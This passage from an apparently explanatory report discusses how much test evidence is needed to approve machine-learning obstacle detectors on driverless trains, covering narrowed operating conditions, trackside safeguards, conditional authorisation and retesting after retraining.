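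SMIRK has an easier task than obstacle detection on a driverless train. Its emergency brake supports a driver who remains responsible, so if it misses a pedestrian, the car is no less safe than one without the system. A driverless train has no driver to brake if the system misses an obstacle.

The two methods also find different gaps. The work on British pedestrian crossings started from the car's task, much as AMLAS does, and revealed that its dataset contained no pelican crossings. A general list of weaknesses would probably not have included anything so specific. The safe.trAIn list, however, reminds developers of problems that are easy to forget, such as wrong labels or a poor split between training and test data. A maker could reasonably use both methods, though neither provides a way to calculate how much evidence is enough.

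### Limits that shrink the test

A maker needs less evidence if it seeks approval for a narrower set of operating conditions. The earlier list of attributes for people on the track had 6,480 combinations. If the train runs only by day, in dry weather and slowly enough that only the two shortest distances matter, 216 combinations remain. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each takes about 65,000 encounters instead of 1.9 million. At 48 staged encounters a day, that is still 1,350 working days, so the maker would also have to argue that some combinations are similar enough to test together.

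Thomas and Conrad recommend dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, each with its own requirements and tests. This helps an assessor find conditions that the training data do not cover. It also makes testing longer, because every part needs its own encounters. Fifty parts would need about 15,000 encounters for the same 1% target.

The limits are useful only if the train can detect when it is about to leave them. Suppose fog accounts for 1% of encounters, the detector misses 10% of people in fog, and a fog monitor stops the train nine times out of ten. Undetected fog then adds 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%, to the overall miss probability. That is negligible against a 1% target, but it is about 80 times the total permitted for the freight train. The limits also cost money, because an operator whose driverless trains have to stop at dusk still needs drivers for the evening.

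Conventional safeguards can do part of the network's job. Thomas and Conrad list simple algorithms that check the network's output, monitors that recognise unfamiliar images, and comparisons with maps and position data. They expect a single learned component to reach at most a low level of safety integrity, so more demanding uses need these safeguards.

Trackside safeguards help by making encounters rarer. If fences halve the number of people on the line, the detector can miss twice the share of them at the same hazard rate, so the test needs half as many encounters. Fences alone would not make the freight-train test feasible, because they would have to make encounters about 170 times rarer to reduce it from 2.5 million encounters to 15,000.

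The Bremen group accepts driverless operation for slow freight trains and metros but not for high-speed passenger trains. The reasoning is partly sound, because slow trains stop sooner and metros have few unexpected obstacles. But the freight-train result also relies on the channels of the three-module design missing obstacles almost independently, and a speed limit does not provide evidence that they do.

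### Approval with conditions

A European vehicle authorisation can specify the area of use and attach restrictions, so an authority could approve a detector for one route, a maximum speed and certain weather, and extend the permission later. AutomatedTrain's driverless runs between siding and platform are one such narrow use. *Umrüstung eines S-Bahn Elektrotriebzuges der BR 430 für das Förderprojekt AutomatedTrain* (2026) describes how engineers converted a suburban train for these runs and what railway-specific evidence the conversion required.

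The conditions should state in advance what evidence would justify an extension and which failures would end the permission. Service records can support a modest extension. A hundred trains running day and night would have enough encounters in a year to support a claimed miss rate of about 1%, if somebody could verify that the detector missed none of them. Supporting a claim of 0.1% would take about ten years with unchanged software.

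Those encounters are evidence only for the conditions in which they occurred. A clean record at 40 km/h in daylight provides very little evidence about performance at 120 km/h at night, when the detector has to find people much further away. To extend the permission to faster trains, the operator could collect evidence in shadow mode at the higher speed.

### Retesting after retraining

Every retrained version raises the question of whether the approval still applies. Under Regulation 402/2013, the maker has to judge whether a change is significant, based on, among other things, how serious a failure would be, how new the technology is and how easily the change can be reversed. The maker must also consider recent changes that seemed insignificant on their own, so it can't avoid a new assessment by splitting a large update into small ones.

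safe.trAIn's answer was to put every change to a network or its data through the whole assurance process immediately. Software retrains the network, runs the tests, calculates the scores and updates the affected parts of the safety case. Meller and colleagues demonstrated the automatic production of evidence for two components, the track detector and one stage of the sensor fusion.

This saves a lot of paperwork but does not produce new encounters, and recordings that developers reuse for every version gradually lose their value as a test.

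A maker with a 1% target has time to collect new evidence for each update. Staging 300 new encounters takes just over six days, so monthly updates would occupy the test track for about 75 days a year. The test of twenty separate conditions described earlier takes about 320 working days, so the maker could repeat it less than once a year. For the freight-train target, the maker could not retest by staging new encounters at all.

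### Whether present evidence can be enough

Those who think current evidence can suffice within narrow limits have a good quantitative case. At 40 km/h on a known route, a train can stop within 90 m, and a person at that distance fills dozens of pixels in the image. A team can stage several hundred encounters there in a week or two and repeat them for the next version of the system. If the approval body accepts a miss rate of 1%, that many encounters can be enough to demonstrate it statistically.

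The opposing view is that statistics were not the only problem. Test encounters also have to represent real ones, and safe.trAIn could not convince its assessor that they did, even with a 1% target. The project tested with dummies on a single closed line, and the gap between its synthetic images and reality was unknown. EN 50716 also still discouraged the technique, and the detector did not work well enough.

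The second view describes safe.trAIn more accurately, but a more limited application may still be possible. A depot has few kinds of obstacle, staff can control who enters, and the maker can test on the same tracks the train will use. A regional line has none of these advantages. Approval there would depend on whether the authority accepts a standard close to the driver's, and on far more varied encounters than the project had. For a high-speed line, the detector would also have to find people more than a kilometre away, and no staged test or public dataset described so far comes close to showing that it can.
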